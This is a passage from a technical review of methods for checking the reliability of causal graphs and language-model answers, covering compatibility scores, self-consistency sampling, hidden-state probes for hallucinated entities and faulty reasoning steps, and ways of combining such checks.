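PC first receives {X, Y, Z₁}. Fertiliser use and rainfall are independent of each other, but both are correlated with yield. This is the usual pattern for two separate causes of a common effect, so PC outputs X → Y ← Z₁. It then receives {X, Y, Z₂}. The price is correlated with fertiliser use but happens to be independent of yield. PC finds the same pattern with fertiliser use as the common effect and outputs Y → X ← Z₂.

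The graphs differ in the arrow between X and Y, so they are not graphically compatible. They also imply different results if farmers changed their fertiliser use. The first implies p(y | do(x)) = p(y | x), so yield would change by as much as the correlation suggests. The second implies p(y | do(x)) = p(y), so yield would not change. Both could hold only if fertiliser use and yield were independent, and the data show that they aren't.

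The conflict arises because PC assumes faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the causal structure requires it. Here the price is independent of yield by coincidence, but PC treats the independence as a result of the causal structure. More data would not help, because the coincidence holds in the whole population. For the same reason, comparing PC's outputs on two random halves of the farms would not reveal the error.

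### What an incompatibility proves

Faller and colleagues prove that if every set of variables meets the algorithm's assumptions, then with enough data the outputs are almost certain to be compatible. This is because each output is then very likely to be the true graph with some variables left out, and graphs that come from the same true graph must fit together. If each of ten outputs has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of any incompatibility is at most 10%. An incompatibility therefore means that the data violate an assumption or that the sample is too small.

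They also prove that the test can catch two well-known algorithms, FCI and RCD, which both allow for hidden common causes. On some data, each gives incompatible outputs however large the sample. For RCD, which assumes linear effects, the proof uses two models:

- Model A: X₁ = X₃ + N₁ and X₂ = X₁ + X₃ + N₂.
- Model B: X₁ = X₃ + N₁ and X₂ = 2X₁ − X₃ + N₂.

Here X₃, N₁ and N₂ are independent and have the same non-Gaussian distribution. In both models, X₁ = N₁ + X₃. Substituting this into the equations for X₂ gives X₂ = N₁ + N₂ + 2X₃ in model A and X₂ = 2N₁ + N₂ + X₃ in model B. Swapping N₁ and X₃ turns one model's formulas into the other's, so X₁ and X₂ have the same joint distribution in both. But if someone raises X₁ by 1, X₂ rises by 1 in model A and by 2 in model B.

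A dataset can therefore contain X₁, X₂ and two further variables, one related to X₁ and X₂ as X₃ is in model A and the other as X₃ is in model B. RCD will find an effect of 1 or 2 depending on which further variable it receives. The proof shows that such data exist but doesn't show that they are common.

An algorithm can pass both tests on any data even though its output is useless for learning about causes. Faller and colleagues describe one that sorts the variables by entropy, a measure of how unpredictable each is. It draws an arrow from each variable to every later one and adds a double-headed arrow between every pair. The order of two variables doesn't depend on which others are present, so the graphs always fit together. Because the double-headed arrows allow for hidden causes everywhere, the graphs don't imply any particular value of p(y | do(x)).

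A failed test is evidence against the algorithm, not any particular graph. An algorithm might output the true graph when given all the variables but still contradict itself on smaller sets. Faller and colleagues argue that such an algorithm is still untrustworthy, because it reached the right answer from false assumptions or by luck.

In practice, complete compatibility is rare, so they also measure how incompatible the outputs are. Their main score is the share of variable pairs for which the outputs disagree about a causal effect, out of the pairs for which the algorithm yields a testable claim. They compared RCD's score with the number of arrows it got wrong on 100 simulated datasets that met its assumptions. After they adjusted for how densely connected the true graphs were, the correlation was 0.52, so the score accounted for about a quarter of the remaining variation in error.

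The score can also help choose an algorithm's settings. Faller and colleagues compared strict and lenient settings for the thresholds in RCD's statistical tests. The setting with the better score had fewer wrong arrows in 68% of the datasets and more in 28%. They don't specify what score is good enough or guarantee that an algorithm with a good score is accurate.

### Causal claims from language models

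Stating how two things are related is easier than drawing a whole causal graph, both for people and for language models. *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility* (Jahn and Janzing, 2026) therefore develops a way to check whether pairwise claims, such as "raising literacy by one unit raises income by 0.4 units", are compatible with each other.

If the claims are linear and contain no cycles, they can't contradict each other outright. Jahn and Janzing show that exactly one joint linear model fits the data and all the claims. If matrix A contains the claimed total effects, with ones on its diagonal, the direct effects in the joint model are Γ = I − A⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. But this model may be implausible because it requires strange hidden causes to reproduce the observed correlations.

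For example, suppose three variables each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Someone claims that X₁ affects X₂, X₁ affects X₃, and X₂ affects X₃, each with a total effect of 0.5. Each claim alone fully explains the correlation of its pair. In the joint model, however, X₁ is a common cause of X₂ and X₃, with direct effects of 0.5 and 0.25. This adds 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 to the correlation between X₂ and X₃, so it would be 0.625. The joint model can match the observed 0.5 only if a hidden influence contributes −0.125.

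Jahn and Janzing assume that a joint model should need no more hidden influence than the pairwise claims do, because it includes more of the real causes. Their compatibility score is

score = Σ (hᵢⱼ² − Hᵢⱼ²), with the sum over all pairs i and j,

where hᵢⱼ is the part of the relationship that the pairwise claim leaves unexplained and Hᵢⱼ is the part that the joint model leaves unexplained. In the example, the score is 0 − 0.125² ≈ −0.016. A negative score is evidence against the claims, while a positive score is inconclusive.

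Jahn and Janzing prove that true claims have a positive score on average if the direct effects are random, independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. In their simulations, most lists of true claims scored above zero, and the share of lists above zero fell steadily as they added errors to the claims. The score separated good lists from bad ones better when there were more variables and more arrows between them.

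They then applied it to several language models. Each model received descriptions of seven national statistics, including literacy, income, smoking and life expectancy, along with the correlations between them across countries. It had to put the seven statistics in causal order and estimate the effect for each of the 21 pairs. More capable models tended to score higher, but many scored below zero. Random effects with the same spread as the models' answers scored above zero.

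Random numbers are not better causal claims than the models' answers, so this result reflects properties of the score as well as of the models. Effects chosen at random leave much of each pairwise relationship unexplained, which makes hᵢⱼ large and a positive score easier to get. If a model instead makes the mistake of reporting the correlations it was given as causal effects, every hᵢⱼ is zero and its score can never be positive. This may be one reason for the negative scores.

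Another version of the check needs only a list of yes-or-no claims about whether one variable affects another and whether a hidden cause affects both. Under faithfulness, these claims can contradict each other. For example, if income affects sanitation and sanitation affects life expectancy, then income must affect life expectancy, so a claim that it doesn't is incompatible with the other two. Jahn and Janzing estimated the smallest number of claims that would have to change to make each list compatible. In simulations, this estimate rose with the number of errors they inserted.

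Only one of the language models' lists had no conflicts. It claimed an effect and a hidden cause for every pair, so only a cycle could have caused a conflict. Several other lists with few conflicts also claimed that nearly everything was connected. To limit the influence of such lists, Jahn and Janzing reported separate results for lists that made at most two thirds of the possible claims. Among these lists too, more capable models tended to have fewer conflicts.

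*From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025) suggests using such a check to decide when a causal discovery algorithm should use a language model's guess. The PC algorithm starts with a line between every pair of variables and removes lines when statistical tests find independence. With little data, some tests give wrong results, and the order of testing affects the outcome. Guess2Graph uses the language model's guess only to choose that order, starting with the lines the model predicts are false. The tests still determine which lines are removed, so with enough data the result is correct even if the guess was bad.

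Good guesses helped when data were scarce. With 100 samples from a protein study, guesses from Claude Opus 4.1 raised the accuracy of one version of the method by 15%, and that version beat the methods without guesses by roughly 10 percentage points. In simulations where the guesses were worse than chance, accuracy fell by about 8%.

To avoid such losses, Hiremath and colleagues propose asking the language model for graphs over several overlapping sets of variables and measuring how similar the graphs are where they overlap. If the average similarity is below a threshold, such as 0.7, the system ignores the model's guess and runs ordinary PC on the data alone. They did not include this check in either algorithm they tested.

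They argue that a perfectly accurate expert would always agree with itself, which is true as long as the comparison allows for the extra arrows that appear when a graph leaves out an intermediate variable. But perfect agreement doesn't imply accuracy. A language model that judges each pair only by the variables' names will give the same answer whatever else is in the set, so it will get a perfect score even if its answers are wrong. Like the algorithm that sorts variables by entropy, it avoids conflict by ignoring the other variables.

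### When passing a check is good evidence

A failed check is strong evidence of an error if the rule applies to the questions being compared. When a language model writes the related questions, the rule may not apply, because a reworded question may describe a slightly different event, and the opposite of a question may leave out a possible outcome. Paleka and colleagues used GPT-4o to reject faulty sets of questions. Fluri and colleagues checked their reworded questions by hand but say they may have missed some faulty ones.

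A pass is stronger evidence when wrong answers are less likely to pass. Rules that set an exact value are stricter than rules that set a limit. Suppose a forecaster picks two numbers at random between 0 and 1. The rule for "P implies Q" requires only that the first be no greater than the second, so half of these pairs pass. If the rule is instead that the two numbers must sum to 1, with a tolerance of 0.1, only 19% pass.

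The strictest checks leave just one acceptable answer. Faller and colleagues give an example with FCI in which one dataset contains variable i, another contains variable j, and both contain k and two other variables. Nobody has measured i and j together, and the datasets alone don't determine their covariance, since both 3 and 3.5 would fit. But in FCI's graphs for the two datasets, i affects k, and k affects j without any hidden common cause. So i can be related to j only through the variables in both datasets, and their covariance must be 3. If someone later measures i and j together and finds 3, FCI has passed a test that it could easily have failed.

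A simple decision rule can pass a self-compatibility check even if its decisions are wrong. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse. The model denied bail to a suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record in only 78 cases (5%). The researchers suggest that it did well because each case consisted of a few facts, so a model could apply a simple rule. A rule that denies bail to everyone would never fail this check, because it would never grant bail to the version with the worse record.

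A wrong belief can pass the check if the model's other answers are consistent with it. The check catches a model that calls Sydney the capital of Australia if the model also places the parliament in Canberra, but not if it places the parliament in Sydney. The related questions should therefore draw on facts that the model is likely to have learned separately. Rewording the original question is less useful, because the same false belief can produce the answer to every version.

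Before relying on a check, developers can test it with answers that contain no information, such as a constant 0.5, random effects, or a graph that connects everything. If those answers pass, a model's pass is little reason to trust the model.

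## Can the checks locate an error inside a long answer?

A single score is of little use for a biography that contains 30 facts. Even if each fact has an independent 97% chance of being right, the biography is free of errors only 40% of the time. Most biographies would therefore count as "incorrect", including many with just one mistake. The reader also couldn't tell from a low score which fact to check.

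Scoring each claim, token or reasoning step avoids this, but the labels are harder to get. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which splits long answers into single claims, rewrites each claim to make sense out of context, and has GPT-4o label it. Smaller units are also less likely to contain an error. In the example, 60% of the biographies contain an error but only 3% of the claims are wrong, so a larger share of the flags will be false alarms.

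Claims in one answer also depend on each other. If a model confuses a politician with a musician of the same name, most of what it writes about albums and tours will be wrong. A thousand claims from 40 biographies therefore provide less evidence about a detector than answers to a thousand unrelated questions. Developers should also put all claims from one answer in the same set when they split their data into training and test sets.

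### Comparing claims across samples

SelfCheckGPT scores whole sentences, but one sentence can contain several claims. *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2024) checks each claim separately. For example, it splits one sentence about the footballer Rodrigo Hernández into five claims about his nationality, profession, position, club and league. A language model extracts the claims, and a small entailment model judges whether each of 20 further samples supports each claim. A claim's score is the share of samples that support it.

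Unlike a short sample, a long one may leave out the fact being checked. RELIC therefore also turns each claim into a question, such as "What is Rodrigo's nationality?", and looks for the answer in every sample. It can then show separately how many samples contradict the claim and how many don't mention it.

Cheng and colleagues tested the scores on biographies by two early OpenAI models. InstructGPT's biographies contained 26 claims on average, and human annotators labelled 42% of them as unsupported by evidence. ChatGPT's contained 35, with 31% unsupported. The AUROC, measured within each biography and then averaged, was 0.86 for InstructGPT and 0.76 for ChatGPT. Because it was measured within each biography, differences in how obscure the people are can't explain these results.

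High support was a more reliable sign that a claim was true than low support was that it was false. On average, only 56% of InstructGPT's samples supported a true claim, compared with 16% for a false one. Many true claims had little support, so a system that flags every claim with a score below 0.5 would flag many correct ones.

Cheng and colleagues also inspected the 10% of claims labelled false that had the most support. Annotators had mislabelled 80 of the 171 claims from InstructGPT and 92 of the 129 from ChatGPT, all of which were true. The AUROC figures therefore probably understate how well the method works. Of InstructGPT's 91 real errors, 40 arose because the model had described the wrong person, and others were wrong numbers or outdated facts. The model repeats these errors across samples, so comparing more samples would not reveal them.

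More recent work tries to account for the links between claims. *IUQ* (2026) starts from the same share of supporting samples, but adjusts each claim's score according to how unfaithful the earlier claims in the answer appear to be. *DECK* (2026) proposes combining a claim's support across samples with the probabilities of the tokens that express it, but its experiments cover only short answers. It also names two unsolved problems: samples may reword or reorder the same claim, which makes claims hard to match, and different wordings of one claim have different token probabilities.

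### Scoring each token

A reliability head can score every token as the model writes it, without drawing further samples. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained such heads to find invented entities, their term for names, dates, citations and similar details. An entity occupies a definite stretch of text, so all its tokens can share one label. A claim, however, may be spread over a sentence, and a system often has to wait for the sentence to end before extracting it.

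To get the labels, Obeso and colleagues asked models for detailed answers about people, scientific topics, court cases and published references. Claude 4 Sonnet then marked the entities and searched the web for evidence. The researchers counted an entity as fabricated if Claude judged it unsupported or found too little information to decide.

A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In a larger check, the researchers inserted 904 errors into passages based on Wikipedia. The labelling system caught 81% of them but flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. If these rates hold for ordinary answers, about 36% of the "fabricated" labels are right when 10% of entities are fabricated, and about 69% are right when 30% are fabricated.

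The simplest head is a linear probe that estimates the probability that a token belongs to a fabricated entity. Training it to give every token in the entity a high score would be a mistake, because in "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two losses:

L = (1 − ω) Σ wᵢ CE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σ CE(yₛ, max pᵢ).

CE is the cross-entropy loss for one example. The first sum runs over all tokens, with a weight w of 10 for those inside entities and 1 for the rest. The second runs over entities and uses only the highest token score in each. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the emphasis from single tokens to whole entities. Suppose the three tokens of a fabricated date score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The token losses add up to 4.7 before weighting, mostly from the two low scores, but the entity loss is only 0.11 because it uses only the 0.9. For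 a genuine entity, the entity loss is low only if every token scores low.

The table shows the AUROC on answers from Llama 3.3 70B. HealthBench consists of medical questions that were not in the training data.

| Method | LongFact, long answers | HealthBench, long answers | TriviaQA, short answers | MATH, whole solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
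| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Obeso and colleagues adapted semantic entropy for long text, where it did much worse than on trivia. The comparison on long answers favours the probes, because the same system labelled their training and test data and they could have learned its mistakes. The maths results suggest that this doesn't fully explain the probes' advantage, since those solutions have no entities to label. But each maths solution got a single score, so the test doesn't show that the probes can find the faulty line.

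The best probe caught only 72% of the fabricated entities on LongFact at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the genuine ones. In an answer with 50 entities, five of them fabricated, it would correctly flag about four entities and wrongly flag four or five. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use.

Training linear probes on short answers takes fewer resources, but in tests on Llama 3.1 8B, these probes scored about 0.10 lower in AUROC on long answers than probes trained on long answers. On short answers, the probes trained on long answers trailed by less than 0.05.

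Scoring entities also misses some kinds of error, such as a false claim that one real company bought another. The labelling system sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, but the method was not designed for them.

### Finding the faulty step in a chain of reasoning

Faulty steps are harder to define than invented names. A model may make a mistake and correct it later, or take a valid step that leads nowhere. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, therefore define the faulty step by whether the model can still recover after it. They cut a failed attempt after a given step, have the model write several new continuations, and record the share that reach the right answer. If Vₜ is this share after step t, the best chance from that point onwards is

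V*ₜ = max(Vₜ, Vₜ₊₁, …, V_T),

where T is the last step. The faulty step is the first one at which V* is 0.1 or less. For example, suppose the shares from step 0, before any reasoning, to step 5 are 0.50, 0.63, 0, 0.38, 0 and 0. Step 2 looks fatal, but the attempt recovers at step 3, so the faulty step is step 4.

Two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, attempted about 36,000 hard maths problems, usually four times each. In 56% of the smaller model's failed attempts, the chance of success was negligible from the start, so there was no faulty step to find. Another 39% became unrecoverable partway through, and the remaining 5% stayed recoverable throughout.

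The table compares probes on hidden states with the best baselines that don't use hidden states. For predicting whether the final answer is right, the baseline is a classifier that uses eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracks. For locating the faulty step, the baseline always picks the step at the same fraction of the way through the attempt.

| Task | Model | Probe | Baseline |
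|---|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the final answer is right (AUROC) | 4B | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| | 8B | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Locate the faulty step within two steps | 4B | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| | 8B | 42.9% | 50.3% |

The probes had a small advantage in predicting the final answer but none in locating the faulty step. On the 4B model, Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe directly on the positions of faulty steps, and it did not beat the fixed rule in any of ten runs. The rule does well because faulty steps tend to come late, at a median 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model.

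The ordinary correctness probe also missed many of the attempts that became unrecoverable partway through, which are the ones with a step to locate. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepted 81% of these attempts by the 8B model, compared with 47% of those that remained recoverable.

The hidden states may still contain the information. Averaging five of the 4B probes beat the fixed rule by 2.6 percentage points in one version of the training but did not clearly beat it in another. The labels are noisy because they come from only 4 to 16 continuations per step. The researchers also found that they had read the hidden states too early in the text, so in about half of the attempts the reading for the final step came from an earlier step.

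A search can look for an error without a probe by generating new continuations from different points in the answer and grading them. One such search tested about seven points per attempt and came within two steps of the labelled position 80% of the time. This figure overstates the search's accuracy because the search used the same continuations that had produced the labels. Grading the continuations also requires the correct answer, which a system in ordinary use doesn't have.

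### When the outcome becomes predictable

A head can sometimes predict failure long before any faulty step occurs. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained linear probes on hidden states from different points in Qwen3-8B's reasoning on 750 easy and 750 hard maths problems. The probe's AUROC was already 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning.

Four tokens are too few to contain much of a solution, so the probe was probably using mainly information about the question. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor given only a problem's group would have an AUROC of 0.77. The probe scored 0.77 on the easy problems alone and 0.72 on the hard ones alone, so it detected more than which group a problem was in. However, each group covered two difficulty levels, and differences in difficulty within a group could explain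 some of this performance.

The AUROC fell later in the reasoning as the mix of problems changed. Easy problems finish sooner, so the 566 of 1,500 attempts still running at 512 tokens were mostly on hard problems, and the probe could no longer gain from telling easy problems from hard ones. When David analysed easy and hard problems separately, the probe's accuracy stayed nearly constant, so the fall in AUROC doesn't show that the signal faded. A fair comparison between early and late predictions must use the same problems at every point.

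David also stopped every attempt at 512 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. The probe may therefore partly predict which problems need long solutions, as in Kirin's early tests. The Gnosis tests on partial answers allowed much longer generations, but their results don't distinguish detecting mistakes from detecting difficult problems either.

### Stopping, rewriting and marking

Stopping a long answer at the first suspicious token is risky, because every entity is another chance for a false alarm. If a detector has an independent 10% chance of flagging each genuine entity, an answer with 45 of them has less than a 1% chance of finishing. For 90% of such answers to finish, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.2% per entity.

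Obeso and colleagues tried this kind of stopping on short factual questions, where the problem is less severe. Without it, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping raised the accuracy of the remaining answers, but reducing false answers meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

Rewriting from a doubtful step requires finding the step and producing a better one. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) had a model write questions about its own partial solution and used a probe to estimate its chance of success. If the estimate was low, a second copy of the model answered one of the questions and the first copy rewrote the step. The probe's estimates were reasonably accurate, but the rewriting was as likely to make a correct attempt wrong as to fix a wrong one. On a set of competition maths problems, Qwen3-4B's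 accuracy without extended reasoning went from 86.6% to 85.6%, a difference well within the margin of error.

If a system can't locate the faulty step, starting again is often safer than keeping most of the attempt. Prefix consistency keeps the first 75% of the tokens. In attempts like those of Subhnil's group, where the median faulty step came 70% to 75% of the way through, those tokens would include the faulty step about half the time. If the problem is too hard for the model, a fresh attempt is also unlikely to help, and a stronger model is a better choice.

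False alarms matter less when a passage is marked for a human reader, who can check it and keep it. RELIC places small bars above key words to show how many samples agree, and clicking opens the conflicting passages. Ten people used it to check a biography of Don Featherstone, the designer of the pink plastic flamingo. Some deleted any detail that most samples left out, while others kept such details unless a sample contradicted them. When the samples gave different Massachusetts towns as his birthplace, two people edited the text to name only the state.

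Participants rated the system's ease of use at 5.7 out of 7 on average, but their confidence when using it at only 4.6. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether the edited biographies were more accurate. Marks could also make readers less careful with unmarked text, where an error the model makes consistently would appear well supported.

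## How should the checks be combined?

Suppose a reliability head misses 25% of a model's errors and a self-consistency check misses 30%. A system that flags every answer flagged by either check misses only the errors that both checks miss. If the misses are independent, the system misses 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of the errors. But if 80% of the errors that the head misses also pass the consistency check, the system misses 0.25 × 0.80 = 20%, which is not much better than the head's 25%.

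A second check also adds false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 10% of right answers, independently of the other, a system that flags an answer when either check does will flag 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of right answers. Flagging only the answers that both checks flag would cut this to 1% but let more errors through.

| Rule | Errors caught, independent misses | Errors caught, 80% overlap | Right answers flagged |
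|---|---|---|---|
| Head alone | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| Consistency check alone | 70% | 70% | 10% |
| Flag if either does | 92.5% | 80% | 19% |
| Flag only if both do | 52.5% | 65% | 1% |

The fair comparison for the "either" rule is a head with a stricter threshold, because that also catches more errors but raises more false alarms. If the head's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a head that wrongly flags 19% of right answers catches about 86% of errors. The "either" rule catches 92.5% when the two checks' misses are independent, but only 80% when they overlap. If they overlap, developers would do better to drop the consistency check and adjust the head's threshold.

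False alarms can overlap too, because a hard question that the model happens to get right may trigger both checks. The "either" rule then flags at least 10% but fewer than 19% of right answers. Developers therefore need to measure both overlaps on their own graded answers.

The "either" rule suits tasks where a missed error is very harmful and someone has time to review the flags. The "both" rule suits tasks where errors are rare or each flag takes a lot of work to investigate. If 40 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the "either" rule catches 32 to 37 of the errors and raises about 182 false alarms, while the "both" rule catches 21 to 26 and raises about 10.

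### How much do the misses overlap?

Both checks tend to miss consistent errors, so their misses overlap even if the checks are otherwise unrelated. Suppose 25 of 100 errors are consistent. The consistency check misses all 25 and 5 of the others, for a total of 30. The head misses 15 of the consistent errors, which are also harder for it to detect, and 10 of the others, for a total of 25. Even if the misses are independent among the other 75 errors, about 16 errors get past both checks, roughly twice the 7.5 expected from multiplying the overall miss rates.

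Few studies report how many errors two checks both miss, and none of those below does so for a reliability head and a self-consistency check. But readers can calculate the number from any study that reports the share of errors caught by each check and by the "either" rule. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports these figures for two uncertainty scores on a 72-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. One score missed 11.5% of the errors and the other missed 9.4%. If the misses had been independent, both scores would have missed the same 1.1% of errors, but the "either" rule missed 7.6%. This means that about 81% of the errors missed by the better score were also missed by the other. The two scores shared most of their misses, although the paper presents them as complementary and the "either" rule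 did have the best balance of precision and recall.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) studied the overlap between semantic entropy and a score based on token probabilities, using four language models and seven sets of tasks, including financial summaries and handwritten cheques. For 39% to 99% of the questions that the model got wrong, depending on the task, all ten sampled answers had the same meaning, so semantic entropy was zero. Among those questions, 21% to 56% also had less token uncertainty than the median question that the model got right, so a threshold low enough to catch them would flag more than half of the right answers. Multiplying the ends of the two ranges puts the share of errors that escape both signals somewhere between 8% and 55%, even with a token threshold that flags half of the right answers.

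*DECK* measures how often two detectors disagree about a wrong answer. If they miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the errors, and a share m escapes both, they disagree on

d = m₁ + m₂ − 2m.

In the opening example, d is 40% when misses are independent and 15% when they overlap. Across three models and four question sets, the best consistency score and the best token-probability score disagreed on 21% to 42% of wrong answers. That much disagreement makes a combination worth testing, but the number of errors both detectors miss also depends on how many each one misses.

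One of those sets consisted of questions that have no answer, and the models often made one up, confidently and repeatedly. There was almost no signal to combine, because consistency, token probabilities and the judgement of another language model all had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.59. A linear probe on the last layer of Llama 3 8B was also at chance, although a middle layer contained a weak signal. *DECK* recommends screening out such questions before the model answers them.

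A self-compatibility check can miss the same errors as a self-consistency check, because a model that misreads the question in the same way each time can pass both. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a check that turns the model's reasoning into a small program, changes a quantity in the question, and compares the program's output with the model's new answer. Of the 579 wrong solutions that it could test, 95 (16%) passed. The check couldn't test 29% of the questions because they contained no quantity that could safely be changed.

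### Comparisons on the same data

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) compared hidden-state probes with self-consistency on three open-weight models that answer questions about images, using 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. The table shows the AUROC of each signal.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 7B | PaliGemma 3B | Qwen2-VL 7B |
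|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Probe on the best layer | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Probe on the last five layers | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Agreement of ten samples | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The probes clearly beat sampling on two models with about a tenth of the inference compute, but sampling did better on PaliGemma. Yes-or-no questions are a hard test for self-consistency because they have only one possible wrong answer, so all wrong samples match. The probes also had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of question. On PaliGemma, plain output confidence beat the probe on two broader sets of questions about images, by 0.89 to 0.80 and 0.86 to 0.81.

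Mann and colleagues advise developers to use a probe if its AUROC on held-out questions is at least 0.90, and sampling otherwise. That rule picks the better check for all three models here, but it would reject a probe that scored 0.85 in favour of sampling that scored 0.80. Comparing both checks on the same held-out questions avoids this. The study did not test the two checks together.

A fused score does combine them. Instead of comparing each score with its own threshold, developers fit a small model to both, usually another logistic regression:

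p = σ(a·s₁ + b·s₂ + c),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two scores. A strong warning from one check can then outweigh mild reassurance from the other. Developers should fit a, b and c on answers that the head did not train on. A head looks more accurate on its own training answers than it really is, so the fused score would otherwise rely on it too heavily.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) used this approach to measure what hidden states add to all the other available information. The baseline combined the question, the answer's text, token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement between samples. In one task, the model had to give the catalogue number of a software weakness or hacking technique, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that didn't exist. The other task consisted of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The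 table gives AUROCs.

| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue numbers, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Catalogue numbers, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Hidden states added least to the baseline on the task where they scored highest alone. The baseline was already nearly perfect on that task, partly because the same invented numbers appeared in both training and test answers. A classifier that saw only the catalogue number scored 0.983 for Qwen. The gains look more similar when measured as a share of the baseline's mistakes. In all four rows, adding hidden states corrected 14% to 17% of the pairs that the baseline had ranked wrongly.

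Other combined scores show the same range of gains. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) combined a probe with a perturbation-based check, and AUROC on school maths rose by only 0.004 to 0.014 over the better of the two. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports a larger gain for detecting statements that a source document does not support. A probe on a second model's hidden states scored 0.894, a detector that labels single tokens scored 0.864, and a weighted average of the two scored 0.924. Averaging also reduced the probe's calibration error from 0.073 to 0.037. The token detector was slightly better on text generated from data records, while the probe was much better on summaries.

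Using outside evidence is another way to make the signals differ. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (2025) found that averaging an uncertainty score with a fact-check result beat using either alone in most of its tests.

A fused score needs enough graded answers to learn the weights. Pawar and colleagues had at most 200 questions per task. Their fused classifier had the highest AUROC in nearly half of the comparisons between methods, but it did not lead reliably on GPT-5.4, the newest model they tested. On that model, methods that don't train on graded answers led or tied on six of seven tasks. On reading-comprehension questions, for example, token uncertainty scored 0.75, the best fused classifier 0.68 and semantic entropy 0.48. The leading method's margin of error overlapped with that of at least one other method on every task,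 so the exact ranking is unreliable.

### Deciding which answers to sample

A cascade runs a check that takes little compute on every answer, and a more compute-intensive check only where the first is inconclusive. The amount of compute saved depends on which answers get the second check.

In the earlier case of 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, the head flags 150 wrong answers and 80 right ones. If the system draws ten samples only for those 230 answers and drops the flag when the samples agree, it generates 2,300 extra answers instead of the 10,000 needed to sample every answer. This gives the same result as the "both" rule, so sampling can remove false alarms but can't catch errors that the head missed. The "either" rule saves little sampling because the system must sample the 770 answers that the head passed.

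A compromise is to accept answers with very high head scores, withhold those with very low ones, and sample only for the rest. This works well if the head's mistakes mostly have middling scores. It fails when the head scores a wrong answer very high, as the heads trained by Yax and colleagues often did with consistent errors on new topics.

Pawar and colleagues tried the opposite order. They sampled several answers to every question, used semantic entropy if the answers differed, and used a classifier on token probabilities if they all agreed. This avoids relying on entropy when agreement makes it zero, but it saves no sampling. It also mixes two scales, since an entropy of 0.6 and an error probability of 0.6 don't mean the same thing. That may be one reason this cascade had an AUROC of only 0.41, worse than guessing, on financial summaries by GPT-5.4.

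Cascades can also choose between models. In *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025), a system keeps the smaller models' answer if their answers agree in meaning and otherwise passes the question to Llama 3.1 70B. On reading-comprehension questions, the system used 40% of the large model's computation and scored 84.3%, compared with 82.7% for the large model alone. On news summaries, it scored slightly below the large model.

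Checks based on sampling can be made to use less compute. The Bayesian method in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* needs 41% fewer samples on average to match the accuracy of other estimates of semantic entropy. *Semantic Entropy Probes*, by Kossen, Han and colleagues, uses a single answer to predict the result of sampling.

To train such a probe, Kossen's group recorded the hidden state for one answer to each question, then drew ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They split the questions into high and low entropy at the threshold that made the entropy within each group as uniform as possible. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state. Training needs no answer key, because the labels come from the model's own samples. Running the probe adds almost no computation, while sampling several answers multiplies the computation by five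 to ten.

The probes predicted high entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. Giving Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although it had never been trained on questions with passages.

On familiar kinds of questions, these probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness. On new kinds, their AUROC was higher by 0.02 to 0.11 on average, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is easier to read from hidden states because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world. Sampling answers from the model still worked better than using the probes.

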